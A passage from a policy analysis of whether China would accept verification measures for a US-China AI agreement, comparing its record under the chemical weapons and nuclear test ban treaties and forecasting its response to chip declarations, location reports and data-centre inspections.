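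Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States may therefore be as big an obstacle to an AI inspectorate as China, and the absence of verification from the talks is only weak evidence that China is reluctant to accept it.

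The choice of officials suggests that inspection was not a near-term goal. The Treasury and a vice-premier responsible for trade led the talks, whereas test ban data began flowing in 2014 only after a meeting with a Chinese deputy minister of defence. The link to trade also makes the dialogue vulnerable. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The leaders still met three days later. In 1999, by contrast, Beijing suspended non-proliferation talks after the embassy bombing, though that was a far more serious provocation.

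### Chinese and American specialists

American specialists mostly expect limited cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit had achieved nearly as much as relations allowed. He argued that China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

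Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The arrangement he described resembles the CWC's system of national declarations.

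An incident channel between the two governments would not include inspections like those under the CWC, but it could give both a practical reason to want some verification, even without a treaty limiting AI. Suppose an AI agent from one country broke into a power company's network in the other. The responsible government could say that it was an accident, but the researcher Christopher LaRoche has written that it is unclear how that government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Sealed records from the data centre might help by showing which job was running at the time.

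Chinese commentators put more emphasis on equal treatment and implementation. A China Daily editorial on 12 November 2026 accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, told the South China Morning Post that dialogue was necessary to keep military AI from getting out of control worldwide. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted working teams from both countries to put the leaders' understandings into practice. None of the three addressed inspection in these remarks.

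In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, computer scientists at Tsinghua University, signed a statement on AI safety with Western colleagues in Venice. It called for research into verification methods that protect privacy, and said that states might eventually use them to check each other's safety claims and declarations of large training runs. This is close to what American proponents of compute monitoring want. The signatories were not speaking for their governments, but the statement shows that prominent Chinese experts do not reject verification as an American idea.

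An intermediate step would be to agree on what developers must do before releasing a system. The Caixin op-ed *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026) proposes this as the next subject for the US-China AI dialogue. National regulators could enforce such duties, so China would not have to admit foreign inspectors, but the United States would have to rely on the word of Chinese regulators.

### What each explanation predicts

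The forecasts below assume an agreement that puts the same duties on China and the United States and keeps the results confidential. If a "firm" forecast proved wrong, it would seriously damage the explanation. If a "moderate" forecast proved wrong, it would count against the explanation without refuting it. The explanation could fit either outcome of a "weak" forecast.

| Measure | If secrecy follows from the political system | If secrecy follows from military weakness | If Beijing judges the terms |
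|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Accepts, but reveals little about what the chips do (moderate) | Accepts for civilian sites and omits military ones (firm) | Accepts if the United States cannot use them to enforce its chip controls (moderate) |
| Location reports | Resists for all chips, even with Chinese-made equipment (moderate) | Accepts for civilian chips and refuses for military ones (moderate) | Accepts if both sides control the equipment and it cannot disable chips (weak) |
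| Visits to declared data centres | Resists, but may agree because the findings stay confidential (weak) | Accepts at civilian sites and refuses at military ones (firm) | Accepts with advance notice, a limit on visits and managed access (moderate) |
| Searches of suspected sites | Refuses any actual request (firm) | Refuses at military sites but may agree at civilian ones (moderate) | Signs up if searches are hard to start, with an uncertain response to an actual request (weak) |

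#### Declarations and American chip controls

All three explanations are consistent with China accepting some declarations, so its acceptance would reveal little about its motives. The explanations differ mainly on what Beijing would leave out.

A complete chip inventory could expose smuggling. If inspectors obtained serial numbers from a Chinese data centre, American officials could match them against sales records, find chips that had reached China illegally, and punish the suppliers and the Chinese buyer. Under the CWC, by contrast, a country that declared its plants kept its access to trade in scheduled chemicals.

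Because Beijing judges inspection by its terms, it would ask for something in return, such as an amnesty for chips already in China or looser export controls. It might also insist that an international body hold the inventory and tell Washington only whether the totals were correct. The United States has so far offered no such trade. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted China to have only older chips and would be content if it received none. If Chinese companies are also losing interest in American chips, better access may no longer be enough to persuade Beijing.

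#### Location reports

The explanations differ most clearly over location reports from civilian chips. If Beijing is concerned with controlling information, it should dislike any automatic data stream it cannot stop or edit, wherever the equipment comes from. China's handling of its test ban data before 2014 supports that prediction, but its handling of the data since then counts against it.

Beijing has less reason to resist reporting the locations of large data centres, because satellites can already find most of them and their coordinates would not help an enemy much. Reporting smaller military clusters could expose sites that an enemy may not know about. Even civilian reports could reveal military information if they showed a batch of chips moving from a company to an army base, which is why the forecast is only moderate.

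If Beijing bases its decision on the terms of monitoring, ownership of the equipment should matter a great deal. A Chinese-operated device with a published design would come fairly close to the terms of the test ban stations, which China runs itself, while an American monitoring function inside the chip would not, even if it sent the same information. Any forecast that Beijing would accept such a device is weak, however, because China had those terms for the test ban stations before 2014 and still sent no data.

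#### Visits and searches

Visits to civilian data centres are the intrusive measure China seems most likely to accept, given its record with chemical inspections. It would probably bargain over details, as it did in its 2023 position paper on chemical industry inspections, and ask for a cap on the number of visits and a checklist that limits inspectors' discretion.

The analogy could fail because AI models are easier to steal than chemical processes, and none of the three explanations gives much weight to commercial secrets. A Chinese AI company, like an American one, could object to visits because it feared theft, even if the site had no military customers and the Party had nothing to hide.

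The best test of Beijing's reasons for secrecy would be a request to search an undeclared building owned by an ordinary company. If the reason is military weakness, Beijing could let inspectors in once it had confirmed that the building contained no military work. If the reason is political control, it would probably still refuse, because a foreign government would be publicly accusing China and choosing where to look. If Beijing instead judges each request on its terms, its answer might depend on the evidence, the procedure and the penalty for a false accusation. Beijing agreed to such searches in both earlier treaties, but no one has ever requested one in China.

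### Whether two treaties can support a forecast

The strongest objection to these forecasts is that the CWC and the CTBT differ in too many ways. One concerns chemicals and the other nuclear tests, one binds China and the other is not in force, and one sends visitors while the other relies mainly on sensors. Any of these differences could explain why China has cooperated more fully with the CWC. So could any combination of them. Three differences give

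2³ − 1 = 7

possible sets of causes, and a comparison of the two treaties cannot show which is right. The objection is correct as far as that comparison goes. A forecast that relied only on "China accepts chemical inspectors but withholds nuclear data" would have almost no support.

But China's conduct also varied within each treaty. It began to send data under the CTBT in 2014, although the treaty's subject, legal status and design had not changed since 2013. It stopped in 2018 and resumed in 2019, again without a change in any of the three. Something else must have caused these shifts, most likely the practical arrangements with the CTBTO. The 2014 change also shows that China is willing to provide at least some data without a binding duty to do so.

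Differences between sites are less informative. China admitted OPCW inspectors to factories, a military laboratory and burial sites for Japanese shells, but the treaty required access to all of them, and China refused none. Its bargaining position did vary, since it asked for fewer repeat visits to some of its own plants and stronger verification of Japan's work. That suggests Beijing weighs the advantages and drawbacks of each inspection, though almost any government would do the same.

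The first of China's test ban stations to be certified was potentially one of the most revealing, which is slight evidence against the idea that Beijing feared military exposure.

A simple calculation shows how much this evidence might add. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and the start of data in 2014, the stop in 2018 and the resumption in 2019 are each twice as likely if Beijing judges the terms as they are under either alternative. If the three events are independent, the probability that the terms explanation is right rises from 33 per cent to

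2³/(2³ + 1 + 1) = 80 per cent.

But the stop and the resumption were part of the same dispute, and the 2013 deal involved some of the same institutions. If all three count as a single piece of evidence, the probability is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50 per cent. The lower figure seems more reasonable, especially since analysts identified the relevant terms after they knew what China had done. By the same reasoning, hundreds of routine chemical inspections count as evidence of one sustained policy rather than hundreds of separate decisions.

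Some forecasts do not depend much on which explanation is right. Suppose the chance that China would accept visits to civilian data centres is 70 per cent if it decides based on the terms offered, 70 per cent if military weakness explains its secrecy, and 30 per cent if the political system does. The overall chance is 60 per cent if these explanations are weighted at 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and 57 per cent if they are weighted equally. The probabilities and weights are all guesses.

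A larger uncertainty is whether China's conduct under the old treaties carries over to AI at all. China negotiated both treaties when it was poorer and trying to repair its reputation after 1989. It now competes with the United States for leadership in AI and needs foreign approval less. The record also includes only treaties that China chose to sign, so it probably overstates Beijing's willingness to accept inspection in general. These problems affect all three explanations, and more detail about chemical plants or seismic stations would not remove them.

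### Early signs to watch

If China refused American-made monitoring hardware, that would do almost nothing to show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it. A better test would be to offer China a device that a Chinese company built to a published design and that American specialists could check. If Beijing refused to let even that device report on civilian chips, political control of information would become the more likely reason. Military weakness would become more likely if Beijing accepted the device everywhere except at military sites. Detailed Chinese demands about who owns the device, who pays for it and what it can switch off would suggest that the terms matter most.

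Reciprocal visits to data centres would also help, provided each government had to open the sites the other chose from an agreed list. A guided tour of a showcase facility would reveal little. China already opens satellite launch sites to the public and has reportedly discussed exchanges between nuclear laboratories. If China accepted such visits to commercial data centres but excluded any that also serve the PLA, that would fit the military explanation well, though American negotiators would probably want the same exclusion.

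The incident channel may provide evidence sooner than either of these. That evidence would include whether Beijing reports accidents at its own companies before foreigners discover them, and whether its reports slow down around sensitive political events. Prompt reports of embarrassing failures would be hard to reconcile with the view that the Party resists any loss of control over information. An absence of reports would be harder to interpret, because there may have been no incident above the threshold.

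The dialogue's timetable could also show whether Beijing treats the AI talks as part of a wider bargain. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Beijing suspends the AI talks over tariffs or chip controls and resumes them after a concession, an inspection agreement negotiated through the same channel could be interrupted in the same way, unless the two governments gave it separate staff, funding and legal obligations.
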